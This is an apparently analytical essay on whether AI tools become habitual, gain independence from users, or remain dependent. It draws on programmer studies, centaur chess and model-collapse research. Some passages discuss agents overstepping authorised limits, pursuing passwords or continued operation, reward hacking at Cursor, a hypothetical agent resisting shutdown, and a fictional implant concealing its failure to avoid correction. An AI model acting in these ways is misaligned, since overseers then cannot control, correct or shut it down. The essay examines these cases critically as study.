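Using a chatbot is usually quite unlike using a hammer, because the user attends to the chatbot's words. She writes a question, reads the answer and decides what to do with it. Autocomplete is closer to a hammer, because she can accept a word and continue with her thought. Other AI is hidden, like the motors in a car. People reading their email, for example, seldom think about the spam filter that screened it.

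Programmers can stop noticing a coding agent because they have turned to other work. Some told the research organisation METR that they often worked on something unrelated while an agent was busy. A programmer who does this stops attending to the task as well as the tool, whereas the carpenter stops noticing the tool while concentrating on the task. Unless the programmer is complacent, she will have to come back and examine the result.

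### What happens when people have to do without AI

Adoption figures are a poor guide to whether AI has become a habit. A survey that asks people if they have ever used a chatbot counts someone who tried one last year the same as someone who opens one 20 times a day. Questions about daily use are better, but a person may use AI every day because her employer requires it, or may still decide each time whether it is worth the trouble.

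Counts of AI's output have a different weakness. METR (2026) reports that Claude Code alone writes about 4 per cent of the commits, or saved sets of changes, on the code-sharing site GitHub. That is a large share for a single product, but a small number of heavy users could account for much of it, so it doesn't show how many programmers use AI habitually.

Taking AI away is a better test, and METR did this for another purpose, to find out whether AI speeds up experienced open-source programmers. In its first study, from February to June 2025, METR recruited 16 of them, as Fortune reported. The programmers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, though the programmers had expected it to save them time.

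METR began a second study in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. This time it had trouble recruiting, as more programmers said they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they were withholding some tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI.

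These refusals distort the results. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that each take two hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. AI would cut her total from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67 per cent. If she keeps the two long tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving is only 10 per cent.

METR estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18 per cent for the returning programmers and 4 per cent for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included the possibility that AI made no difference or slowed people down. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger.

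The refusals are better evidence that these programmers valued AI than that they took it for granted. One participant avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. He was weighing up the time involved rather than acting out of habit. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which sounds much more like habit. METR attributes the refusals mainly to programmers' higher expectations of AI, but it had also cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made more of them refuse.

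The refusals also do not show how much AI helps. The programmers in the first study had misjudged its effect, and METR warns that such self-reports can be unreliable. The Next Web suggests that programmers may have come to depend on AI before there was enough evidence of its benefits, since code written faster may also contain more bugs. They could have lost the patience to work without AI even if it saved them little time overall.

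ChatGPT's users faced a different kind of withdrawal in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with its new model, GPT-5. Many protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. ChatGPT still answered their questions, but they missed one particular model, including its manner. The protests show that some people had become strongly attached to it, but not how many, because users who didn't mind the change had no reason to say so. This kind of attachment also differs from taking something for granted, because people can be intensely aware of a companion they would hate to lose.

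A service outage removes the tool without warning, so nobody has time to refuse to work without it. The customer-support agents who stayed faster during an outage had kept their skill, but they may still have tried to use the tool out of habit.

### Whether other people expect it

AI has progressed unevenly toward meeting Ling's conditions. Among programmers, it may already have a critical mass of users. The belief that AI makes them faster serves as a supporting ideology, whether or not it is true. Their working arrangements are changing too, since programmers in a survey reported consulting colleagues less often. If colleagues get used to fewer questions, someone who gives up AI may find it harder to get help.

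Mutual expectation is probably the weakest of the four. A phone is useless for calling someone who doesn't have one, so owners have a reason to want their friends to have one. A chatbot works just as well if none of the user's friends has an account. Expectations can still arise indirectly. If most of a team uses AI to produce a first draft in an hour, the manager may start setting deadlines that a colleague without AI cannot meet. That colleague would then need AI much as people in a town built for cars need a car.

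Elon University's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human* reports the opinions of more than 300 experts, collected between December 2024 and February 2025. They expected AI to become much more deeply embedded. Asked how much adapting to AI would change people's abilities and behaviour by 2035, 61 per cent chose "deep and meaningful" or "fundamental and revolutionary", and 31 per cent chose "moderate and noticeable". Half thought the changes would be for better and worse in about equal measure, 23 per cent thought mostly worse, and 16 per cent mostly better. They expected mainly harm to nine of the 12 human traits listed, including empathy and the willingness to think deeply, and mainly benefit to the other three, including curiosity.

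The university describes this as a non-scientific canvassing of a non-random sample, so the percentages describe the people who replied, not experts in general. It published another report, with 386 responses, in April 2026. According to Elon News Network, the university's student news organisation, the report's front page quotes one contributor, Mel Sellick, the founder of the Future Human Lab, who predicts that people now alive are the last to know what human capacity felt like "before it became inseparable from AI". Neither canvassing measured whether people have stopped noticing AI or could manage without it.

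### What could hinder routine acceptance

Errors that people can see make a tool hard to ignore, as with the faulty mouse. Similar trouble can put people off artificial limbs. Maimon-Mor and Makin cite an estimate that only 45 per cent of arm amputees choose to use one regularly, and they list awkward control, the lack of a sense of touch and complicated training among the reasons. Hidden errors are less of an obstacle, so people could come to accept AI as routine once it makes fewer obvious mistakes, even if it still makes subtle ones.

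Distrust also keeps attention on the tool. The Next Web reports that researchers advise treating AI's code like a junior developer's work and reviewing all of it. Someone who follows this advice may use AI every day but still has to pay attention to what it does. People may also object to what a hidden computer records. Weiser warned that his rooms full of sensors could give a totalitarian government unprecedented power, and he wanted designers to build in privacy protections from the start.

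Having to pay can make people reconsider a tool they would otherwise use out of habit. People check a clock without wondering whether it is worth the money, but a user who pays for each request to an AI agent has a reason to wonder every time. With a flat monthly fee, that reason arises only when the bill arrives or the provider raises the price. METR's experience suggests that money also affects how willing people are to do without AI, and METR hopes that higher pay would persuade more programmers to accept the conditions of its experiments.

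The most distinctive obstacle to taking AI for granted may be that its provider can change it. A hammer stays the same overnight, but OpenAI could replace GPT-4o for all its users at once, and Cursor can update its coding agent several times a day. People may not notice small improvements, but when a change stops familiar requests from working, they have to pay attention to the tool again and may consider a competitor's.

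These obstacles matter less once people expect one another to have the technology. Drivers complain about traffic and the cost of fuel but keep their cars because their jobs and shops are too far to walk to. *The Taken-for-Grantedness of Technologies as Social Facts* (2008), notes on another of Ling's talks, describes a feedback loop in which more people buy a technology because society already assumes they have it. As this loop strengthens, it becomes harder to steer how the technology develops and how people use it.

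## Independence: the argument that an integrated tool gains capacities of its own

People can take a tool for granted even though it does nothing without them. AI tools may be different, because they can learn from their users and might eventually need them less. The argument that they will has four premises:

1. A tool in daily use receives traces of how its users work.
2. By learning from these traces, the tool can gain the users' ability and not only a record of what they did.
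3. If the tool pools the traces of many users, or adds trial and error, its ability can exceed that of any one user.
4. When the users' contribution no longer improves the result, people let the tool act alone.

The conclusion is that the tool gains capacities that it exercises without its users. This is a claim about task independence, and it fits Licklider's expectation that partnership with computers would be only a stage. Each of the four premises is true of some machines, but it is much harder to find one machine for which all are true.

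### What the traces leave out

Chess players leave unusually full records. In correspondence chess, they have days to think about each move, and the rules allow them to use computers. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), by the winner of the 32nd world championship, describes one service that records the computer analyses its users run and another that records the moves they play. A player can also look up almost every game an opponent has played.

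Most work leaves a much less complete record. Suppose an estate agent uses an AI assistant to draft descriptions of houses. The assistant receives her requests and corrections, but not the smell of damp that made her delete "well maintained", or the phone call in which the seller admitted to a leak. It could learn that she often deletes the phrase without learning when the phrase is inaccurate.

A defender of the argument can reply that a tool needs only enough traces to reproduce the ability, not all of them. The assistant might also receive more traces in future, from recorded calls or a camera in her glasses. How many would be enough is an open question. Two well-known thought experiments give the machine far more than any current tool receives.

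### A copy under constant correction

In Greg Egan's short story *Learning to Be Me* (1995), people carry a small computer, the "jewel", inside their skulls. It receives the same sights and sounds as the brain and reads the chemical messages in the blood. A second device, the "teacher", compares the jewel's thoughts with the brain's and adjusts the jewel whenever they differ. Most people "switch" in their early thirties, when surgeons connect the body to the jewel and turn off the teacher. The surgeons compare the jewel's outgoing signals with the brain's for a week, then discard the brain. The procedure becomes routine, and the narrator of *Closer*, another Egan story about the device, has it at 18 without qualms.

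The teacher samples only certain critical brain cells, and in the story mathematicians have proved limits on the resulting error. As a teenager, the narrator hopes that this error contains the difference between a person and a machine. His girlfriend points out that a better teacher could always halve the error. The story therefore assumes that traces can be nearly complete, and that they include the thinking itself as well as its results.

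Two months before his operation, the narrator wants to order apples but watches his hand order pineapples. He works out that he is the jewel and that his teacher has broken down. His wishes had matched the body's actions for 28 years only because the teacher kept correcting them. That match had shown how well the jewel could copy the brain under constant correction, but not how well it would do without the teacher.

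Real tools can have the same weakness. Suppose a program drafts contracts of 20 clauses and gets each clause right 95 per cent of the time, provided the earlier clauses are correct. A lawyer who corrects each clause as it appears has to fix about one per contract, and she may think she adds little. Without her, the program has a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) of finishing a contract without a mistake, and an early mistake may spoil the clauses that follow.

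To show that a tool has gained an ability, a developer therefore has to test it without corrections for as long as people intend to use it that way. In the story, the surgeons' test lasts only a week. The narrator suspects that they dare not make it longer, because the brain ages and the jewel does not, so even a perfect copy would eventually drift from the original.

### A brain extension that takes over gradually

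Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, propose a more gradual transfer. They imagine an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain's outer layer, the cortex. It would work with the cortex the way the cortex's two halves work with each other. As a person's brain deteriorated with age, the exocortex would take over more of its functions, and eventually the person might exist entirely in the device.

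The proposal rests on three assumptions. The first is that most of the cortex uses variations of a single method of processing information, so engineers would not have to copy hundreds of different methods. Sotala and Valpola cite experiments on kittens in which researchers rerouted signals from the eyes to the area that normally handles sound, and that area developed visual representations. The second is that scientists already understand fairly well how areas of the cortex come to attend to the same thing. Sotala and Valpola favour the theory that areas influence one another's interpretations and the interpretation with the most support wins. The brain and the exocortex would therefore need enough connections for each to change which interpretation wins in the other. The third is that the cortex already moves memories and functions between areas, so it could also move them into the device.

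The exocortex would exchange signals with the brain while the person was thinking, rather than learn from a record of finished work. Each side would learn, probably over months or years, what the other's signals meant. This might avoid the jewel's weakness, since the device would do part of the thinking from the start. But Sotala and Valpola expect an exocortex to need at least millions of connections. For comparison, 200 to 250 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of the brain, and the speech interface that the paralysed man uses at home has 256 electrodes.

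Even then, the traces would be incomplete. Sotala and Valpola acknowledge that engineers would also have to replace the brain regions outside the cortex. They note that an adult cortex has lost much of its ability to reorganise, although they think it can still adapt if changes happen slowly enough.

If the transfer succeeded, the user would, on Sotala and Valpola's account, still be there, thinking with different hardware, so it isn't obvious that a tool would be acting without her. Describing the result that way makes sense only for someone who believes that she died during the transfer.

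### Chess programs that outplayed their teachers

The clearest evidence that traces can give a machine an ability comes from a much simpler case, chess. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on games that people had played on Lichess. The training data contained only the text of the moves and the result, without the rules, the position of the pieces or the players' ratings. They trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500.

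Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings. A model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, higher than any player in their training data. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

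It seems odd that an imitator can beat everyone it imitates, and Zhang and colleagues prove that exact imitation cannot. If *k* players contribute equally, a model that learns perfectly gives each move the average of their probabilities:

*f*(move) = [*f*₁(move) + … + *f*ₖ(move)] / *k*

If it chooses moves with these probabilities, its expected score is the average of the players' expected scores, so it cannot be higher than the best player's.

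However, a program doesn't have to choose moves with the probabilities it learned. A setting called temperature, τ, controls how strongly it favours likely moves. Usually, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose three players each find the best move in a position half the time, and otherwise each makes a different mistake. The program learns a probability of 50 per cent for the best move and about 17 per cent for each mistake. At a temperature of 1, it finds the best move half the time, as the players do. At 0.5 it finds it 75 per cent of the time, and at 0.25 about 96 per cent. When the temperature is near zero, it finds the best move practically every time.

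Lowering the temperature works like a majority vote among the teachers. Zhang and colleagues prove that it lets a model outperform its best teacher if and only if always choosing the most probable move would. This condition holds for a single teacher who knows the best move but sometimes picks one at random. It also holds for several teachers who are each expert in different positions and guess in the rest, provided the test includes positions from more than one teacher's speciality.

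The method fails when players tend to make the same mistake. If 60 per cent of them choose a blunder and 40 per cent the best move, a temperature of 0.5 raises the share of blunders to 69 per cent, and a temperature near zero makes the model blunder every time. The same effect made Glickman and Sharot's network exaggerate a slight tendency to see faces as sad.

Shared mistakes may explain why the 1500 model did not surpass its teachers. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in its training games when they measured positions that occurred often. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes extra random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in this way. Because there were only three models, it is also possible that programs of this size, which play without seeing the board, cannot get far beyond 1500 whatever games they learn from.

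The experiment supports the second premise, because the models could play games that nobody had played before. But chess suits the premise unusually well. A list of moves determines the exact position, so the traces omit only the players' reasons. In Kongsilp's customer-service test, by contrast, the users' reactions did not show what had happened in the database.

The experiment also gives limited support to the third premise's claim about pooling. At the lowest temperature, the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This is what one would expect if the improvement came mostly from avoiding occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as removing errors and say they have no evidence that it produces new abstract reasoning.

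Trial and error can take a program much further. AlphaZero, from Google's DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and surpassed the strongest conventional programs of its time. It did this without learning from users, so the method that most clearly supports the third premise can make the first unnecessary.

### How long people could help chess programs

Chess also offers the longest test of the fourth premise. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½. Kasparov then proposed "Advanced Chess", in which each player works with a computer. According to the Internet Chess Club (2025), he and Veselin Topalov played the first such match in León, Spain, in 1998. People later called these human–computer teams centaurs, after the mythical creature that is half human and half horse.

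People kept playing in these teams after the programs had surpassed them. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, an essay in The New York Review of Books, Kasparov recalls that in 2003 he could still draw two matches against programs on commercially available machines. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* says that meaningful contests between the best people and the best programs ended in 2005, but argues that a person and a program still develop opening moves together.

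How much the people contributed is uncertain even for the early teams. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, an analysis by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, compared team performances in eight tournaments between 2005 and 2008 with a similar number by programs playing alone in those years. Regan judged the moves using Stockfish 4, a program from 2013. Teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move. But when Regan measured how much errors worsened a player's position, the teams did slightly worse than the programs. The people may have helped, but these results don't show that they made their teams stronger overall.

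Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, followed 112 players across ordinary chess, centaur chess and engine chess between 2000 and 2017. In engine chess, a person selects and adjusts a program before the game, and the program then chooses every move. In ordinary chess, a player whose rating was about 183 points higher was roughly 22 percentage points more likely to win. This advantage almost disappeared in centaur and engine chess. The share of draws rose from 39 per cent in ordinary chess to 54 per cent in centaur chess and 77 per cent in engine chess.

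Skill at working with programs still affected results, and it was unrelated or negatively related to skill at chess. But this doesn't show that people improved on the programs' play, because Krakowski and colleagues mainly compared human–machine teams with each other, and a good operator might beat a bad one by interfering less.

The best evidence for when people stopped helping comes from correspondence chess, where they had the most time to find something the program had missed. Edwards describes winning a 2017 game with a move he had thought of himself and then confirmed with a computer. He writes that such wins were still possible until about two years before his article, when programs based on neural networks became dominant. He won the world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Hans Berliner, an earlier champion,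 had a margin of 12. Some strong tournaments now end with every game drawn.

Edwards dates the change to around 2021. This is one player's judgement, but a champion has little reason to play down the human part of his own game. He still sees some hope for people in slow manoeuvres that programs do not look far enough ahead to find. He tried one in the championship final, but the rule that limits play to 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move stopped him from completing it, and the game was drawn.

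In faster games, a person's main job was often to choose between programs that recommended different moves. *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), a post on Marginal Revolution, a blog the economist Tyler Cowen co-writes, reports that a program now makes this choice too.

In *Gwern about centaurs*, avturchin (2018) shared a general forecast that the writer Gwern drew from this history. Gwern predicted that no useful combination of person and machine would last more than ten years, because the person would soon be only a liability. But if Edwards is right, people contributed to correspondence chess for more than 20 years after the match in León. A commenter objected that chess is weak evidence about other work, because its options are fixed and the players can see the whole position. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov should then not have drawn general lessons from chess either.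 That is a fair response to people who had used chess to promote human–machine teamwork, but it doesn't answer the objection.

Chess also complicates the fourth premise, because people still play it themselves. They hold some tournaments in which programs play alone, but they ban programs from ordinary tournaments and still enter correspondence events that they can hardly win. If people value taking part, they may keep doing so after their contribution stops improving the result.

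### When people and AI do worse together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone tested the value of a human contribution across many other tasks. They pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

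People and AI together did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two tasks from one of the studies discussed.

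| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one will often reject correct advice. Explanations of the AI's answers and statements of its confidence made no significant difference on average, although designers often add them to help people decide when to trust the AI.

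These results support the fourth premise's assumption that a human contribution can stop helping. They also suggest this may happen more often as AI improves, since AI will be better alone at more tasks. But the experiments ended in mid-2023, and about 85 per cent of the results concerned choices between fixed options. In creative tasks, such as producing a text or picture, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone. That gain could have been due to chance, although the difference from decision tasks was statistically significant.

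Whether a person improves a result also depends partly on what the system allows her to change. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person heard the AI's advice and made the final decision, so she could replace a right answer with a wrong one. But if a coding agent's commands need approval from both a person and a reviewing program, a command the program blocks will not run even if she approves it by mistake.

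Vaccaro and colleagues point out that legal, ethical or safety reasons may prevent full automation even where AI does better alone. An average score may also not reflect the reason for having a person there. If a doctor adds nothing in 999 cases but prevents a death in the thousandth, a test with 200 cases will probably not show her value.

### How long agents work alone

AI agents provide a more current test, because people already let them work for long periods without help. METR measures what an agent can do by its time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. METR estimates this by timing people on a set of tasks and giving the agent the same tasks. An agent with an eight-hour time horizon may finish a task in ten minutes, because the hours refer to how long the work takes a person, not how long the agent runs.

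Success half the time is far too low for most unsupervised work. Suppose an agent is equally likely to go wrong at any point in a task. If its time horizon is *h* and a task takes a person time *t*, its chance of success is

2^(−*t*/*h*)

Under this formula, an agent with a time horizon of eight hours would complete 92 per cent of one-hour tasks. To be 99 per cent reliable, it would have to stick to tasks that take a person about seven minutes. Real agents don't follow the formula exactly, but it shows why a long time horizon is not enough to determine how long people can safely leave an agent alone.

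Anthropic's data on Claude Code instead measure how much freedom people give an agent. Experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than beginners, but this is not evidence that their supervision had stopped being useful. They may have been busy, complacent, or willing to accept some mistakes to save time. According to the fourth premise, people step back when they can no longer help, but many may step back earlier.

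### Daily use or general training

The argument is about tools that gain ability because people use them, so the source of the ability matters. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, the Lichess models learned from games between people who had never used the models, and a general language model learns mainly from text that people wrote for other purposes. Such training may make a machine independent at some task, but it doesn't require anyone to use the machine.

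Cursor's coding agent is a better candidate, because the company trains it on people's responses to its work. But the gains Cursor reported from this training were small, and use was only one source of the agent's ability.

Cursor's tests measured how users responded to the agent, so they cannot fully show whether it had become more capable or had come to suit its users better. A developer could measure the contribution of use more directly by training two copies of a model identically, except that one also learns from records of use, and then giving both copies new tasks with no user present.

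The home speech interface depends far more on its user. Its decoder was trained on one man's attempts to speak and needs his brain signals to work, so even a perfect decoder would produce no words when he wasn't trying to speak. In this case, learning from one person made the machine better at serving him without making it any more independent of him.

Daily use may contribute most to independence when the necessary knowledge exists only in a particular workplace. A hospital may have unwritten rules about which surgeons share an operating theatre, how long each actually takes, and whom to call when a list overruns. General training could not supply these details. An assistant that handled the schedule every day could learn them from the staff's corrections, and might eventually do the job without the staff who corrected it. Daily use would then have supplied the last knowledge it needed,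 though its general ability to plan and write would still have come from elsewhere.

Use also has indirect effects, because it shows a developer which tasks customers care about and brings in payments that help fund the next model. These effects may be large, but they depend on the company's decisions, and the tool gains no ability from them until the company trains it.

### Being able to do a task and having a goal

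Even if all four premises were true of one tool, they would not show that it had goals of its own. The Lichess models are a simple counterexample. They were trained to predict the next character in the record of a game, not to win, yet they became better than the players whose games they were trained on. Despite this task independence, they produced a move only when the researchers sent them a game.

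Agents are more complicated, because a long task requires intermediate goals. An agent repairing a website may first need a password, and may need to keep running until the repair is finished. Access and continued operation are useful for almost any task, so agents with very different assignments may seek both. But an agent that seeks a password only to repair the website is still pursuing its user's goal. One test would be to cancel the repair. If the agent then stops looking for passwords, the goal depended on the assignment. If it keeps collecting them across unrelated assignments, the user's request no longer explains its behaviour.

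In 2026, AI companies reported several cases of agents taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. These cases are mainly evidence of task independence, because the agents carried out complex actions without help and beyond the limits people had set. An agent can break rules to achieve an assigned goal, as an employee might break into a locked office to meet a deadline. Such rule-breaking can do as much damage as an agent pursuing a goal of its own, but it would be evidence of goal independence only if neither the assignment nor the training explained the agent's goal.

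Training can also produce goals by accident. Cursor's agent learned to issue invalid commands because a flaw in the company's reward reinforced them, although nobody at Cursor wanted them. If a system kept pursuing such a goal in new situations after the reward was gone, it would come much closer to goal independence. Task independence would then matter because an unsupervised system has more opportunity to act on the goal before anyone notices.

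Egan's jewel does have a goal of its own. Once its teacher fails, it wants to survive, and it tries to hide the failure from the surgeons so that they won't correct it. It soon gives itself away, and later guesses that it survived because the hospital covered up the failure. But the jewel had copied an entire person, including his fear of death. A program that learned only how he kept his accounts would not have copied that fear. Language models are a harder case, because the text they learn from contains people's fears and ambitions as well as their skills. People who deny that AI has agency can reply that a system may reproduce such text without wanting anything.

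## Dependence: the argument that such systems remain tools

People who expect AI systems to remain tools often argue that such systems will always depend on people. This can mean at least four things: that an AI system has no needs of its own, that it requires a continuing supply of human data, that it only reorganises what people have produced, or that it acts alone only because people let it. They often make these claims together, but each could be true without the others. For example, a system might never require more human data and still do nothing until someone gave it a task.

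### Why a bacterium has needs

Enactivism traces the mind to the activity by which living things keep themselves alive. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply this idea to language models in *Transforming Agency*. They define an agent by three conditions. It must produce or at least sustain itself, thereby distinguishing itself from its surroundings. Its own needs must determine what is good or bad for it. It must initiate its actions rather than merely react to outside forces.

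A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It constantly rebuilds the membrane and chemistry that keep it going, and would fall apart if it stopped. Sugar is therefore good for it and poison is bad, whatever anyone else thinks, and it steers accordingly. By contrast, when a nurse turns a patient over in bed, the movement serves the patient's needs but isn't his action, because the nurse is its source.

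By this standard, a language model is an automaton, a machine that can carry out long sequences of operations unaided but cannot set its own goals. People maintain it, and its training reduced a measure of error that its developer chose. A wrong answer doesn't endanger the model the way a lack of sugar endangers the bacterium. Barandiaran and Almendros add that a model can often find its own mistakes when someone asks it to, but not otherwise. That example is now dated because, as they acknowledge, developers often build self-checking into their models, though this is also the developers' choice. They also accept that agents partly meet the last condition, because each step an agent takes changes the input to its next.

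A functionalist would define agency by how a system uses information, and Barandiaran and Almendros concede that language models could easily qualify as agents under that definition. On this view, thinking consists of inferences like the one a model makes when it reads a forecast of rain and tells its user to take an umbrella. Barandiaran and Almendros reply that the definition is too broad, because a machine's output is not automatically an action.

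Their standard may be too strict for questions about goals. It explains where an organism's goals come from but doesn't rule out other sources. For example, faulty training could lead an agent to collect passwords it didn't need, and having no needs of its own would not limit the damage it could do.

A good test of whether a system has needs is whether it deals with threats to its own existence and changes what it pursues according to what it needs. This is fairer than requiring complete self-sufficiency, which would rule out bacteria that don't make their own sugar. An AI agent might write software for money, rent the computers it runs on, and move to another supplier when one raises its prices. If its owner had told it to stay solvent, the need would still be part of an assignment, but if it kept earning and moving after its owner had told it to close down, it would be much harder to maintain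 that AI systems have no needs of their own.

### What happens when models train on models

As AI systems write more of the text on the web, developers who collect text there will train new models partly on the output of old ones. Some researchers expect this to cause model collapse, in which models get worse over successive rounds of training. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of the term in the research, ranging from any increase in error to the disappearance of rare material.

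Rare material can disappear when each model learns only from the previous model's output. Suppose a collection of 100 sentences about birds mentions the bittern once. A very basic model produces text by picking sentences at random from the collection, so each sentence it produces has a 1 per cent chance of mentioning the bittern. If it produces 100 sentences, the chance that none mentions the bittern is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. A second model trained only on those 100 sentences cannot mention a bird they leave out. If each model produces 100 sentences to train the next, the chance that the bittern has disappeared is 53 per cent after two rounds and above 80 per cent after ten.

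If this continued long enough, only one sentence would survive. For this kind of model, Schaeffer and colleagues say the expected number of rounds before that happens is proportional to the number of samples multiplied by the entropy of the original collection, a measure of its variety. People have produced about a quadrillion words and word fragments of public text, so by this estimate developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. But a large collection doesn't protect rare material such as the bittern. Something that occurs once in a billion sentences still has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from the next billion. Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose rare material, though they cannot say how much or how quickly.

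The example also assumes that each model learns only from the one before it. Much of the early research made the same assumption, which Schaeffer and colleagues consider unrealistic because the existing text on the internet remains available after a model is trained. If the original 100 sentences stay in the collection, it still includes the bittern.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two cases mathematically, using simple models that fit straight-line relations to noisy data. If the first model's error is *E* and new data replace the old in each round, the error after *n* rounds is

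*E* × *n*

If developers keep all the data, including the original, it is

*E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

The data added in round *i* make up only 1/*i* of the collection at that point, so their noise has less effect in later rounds. Because the error is a squared quantity, 1/*i* becomes 1/*i*². The table gives the results as multiples of *E*.

| Rounds | Error if new data replace the old | Error if developers keep all the data |
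|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

The error in the last column never exceeds about 1.64 times *E*, however many rounds follow. The harm is therefore limited, but the later models are still worse than the first. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also cautions that a model trained on such a growing mixture can perform worse than one trained on the real data alone.

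Experiments gave similar results. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models on children's stories. Test error rose when each model's stories replaced the previous ones, but not when the researchers kept all the stories. When they enlarged the collection each round but used only newly generated stories, the models still got worse, though more slowly, so size alone did not explain the benefit of keeping the originals. With pictures of faces, keeping the originals slowed the decline but did not stop it, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

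GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories in that experiment. The models therefore needed a source that stayed the same, but not one written by people. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) similarly concludes that, in networks of models that learn from one another, a model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing if that other model learned from stable sources.

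These findings weaken the claim that AI needs a continuing supply of human data, because an archive may be enough to prevent collapse. But an archive contains nothing about what happened after it closed, such as a change in the tax rules. The findings also don't show how a model could get better than the archive allows.

Developers can add new information by checking what a model produces and training only on what passes. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a version of this method in which a person or a better model, called the verifier, accepts or rejects each example. In one experiment, a model that generates images of handwritten digits began with 500 real examples. After 40 rounds of retraining on its own filtered images, its digits looked comparable to those from a model trained on all 60,000 real examples.

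In the long run, however, the model's estimates converge on what the verifier believes. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, the model's first estimate is 6, and the verifier believes the answer is 11. As the model trains on the answers that the verifier accepts, its estimate moves from 6 towards 11, improving until it reaches 10 and then getting slightly worse. Yi and colleagues proved that retraining has this effect in a simple statistical model, so the early gains last only if the verifier is unbiased.

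How much a system still needs people depends partly on the task. A program can check every step of a formal proof, and a game's rules determine who has won. No program can check a eulogy this way, so a developer has to rely on people or on a model that learned from people's judgements. To test whether AI still needs people, a developer could stop adding human text and judgements after a set date and train several more generations without them. If these kept improving at tasks such as teaching or negotiation, for which nobody had written a reliable checker, the claim of continuing dependence would be false, although the models would still have learned a great deal from what people wrote before that date.

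### Libraries, markets and large models

Even a model that needs no new human data may only reorganise what people have already produced. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues class large models as cultural technologies, which change how people pass on what they know. Writing, for example, lets a reader learn from someone who died centuries ago, and a library catalogue lets her find the right book without opening the others. They compare the models to writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies, and call discussion of them as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived".

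Markets show that the comparison need not belittle AI. The price of wheat combines the decisions of farmers, millers and traders who mostly never meet. It can reflect more than any of them knows, but nobody thinks that the price wants anything. A language model's answer similarly combines what many people have written. Barandiaran and Almendros reach a similar view from a different starting point and describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks".

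The chess models that outplayed the people whose games they had learned from don't refute this claim. Much of their advantage came from something like a majority vote among those players, just as a market can outdo its individual traders. The comparison with a market fits less well when a system learns by trial and error. AlphaZero used no human games, so its chess was not a reorganisation of anyone's play. As developers of language models use automatic checks more, a smaller share of the models' ability may come from the human record.

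The comparison with bureaucracies also offers only limited reassurance that AI systems will remain tools. A government department is a social technology, but it can refuse permits, take people to court and defend its budget long after its original purpose has gone. A social technology can therefore act, even against the wishes of the people who set it up. A defender of the comparison can reply that officials supply the department's motives, and that a language model has no officials inside it. The dispute then returns to whether training can give a system goals.

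*AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 essay by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, calls it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. If an agent kept pursuing a goal of its own after its user cancelled the task, that would be evidence against this view, because social technologies such as libraries and prices don't have goals of their own.

### Autonomy as a decision

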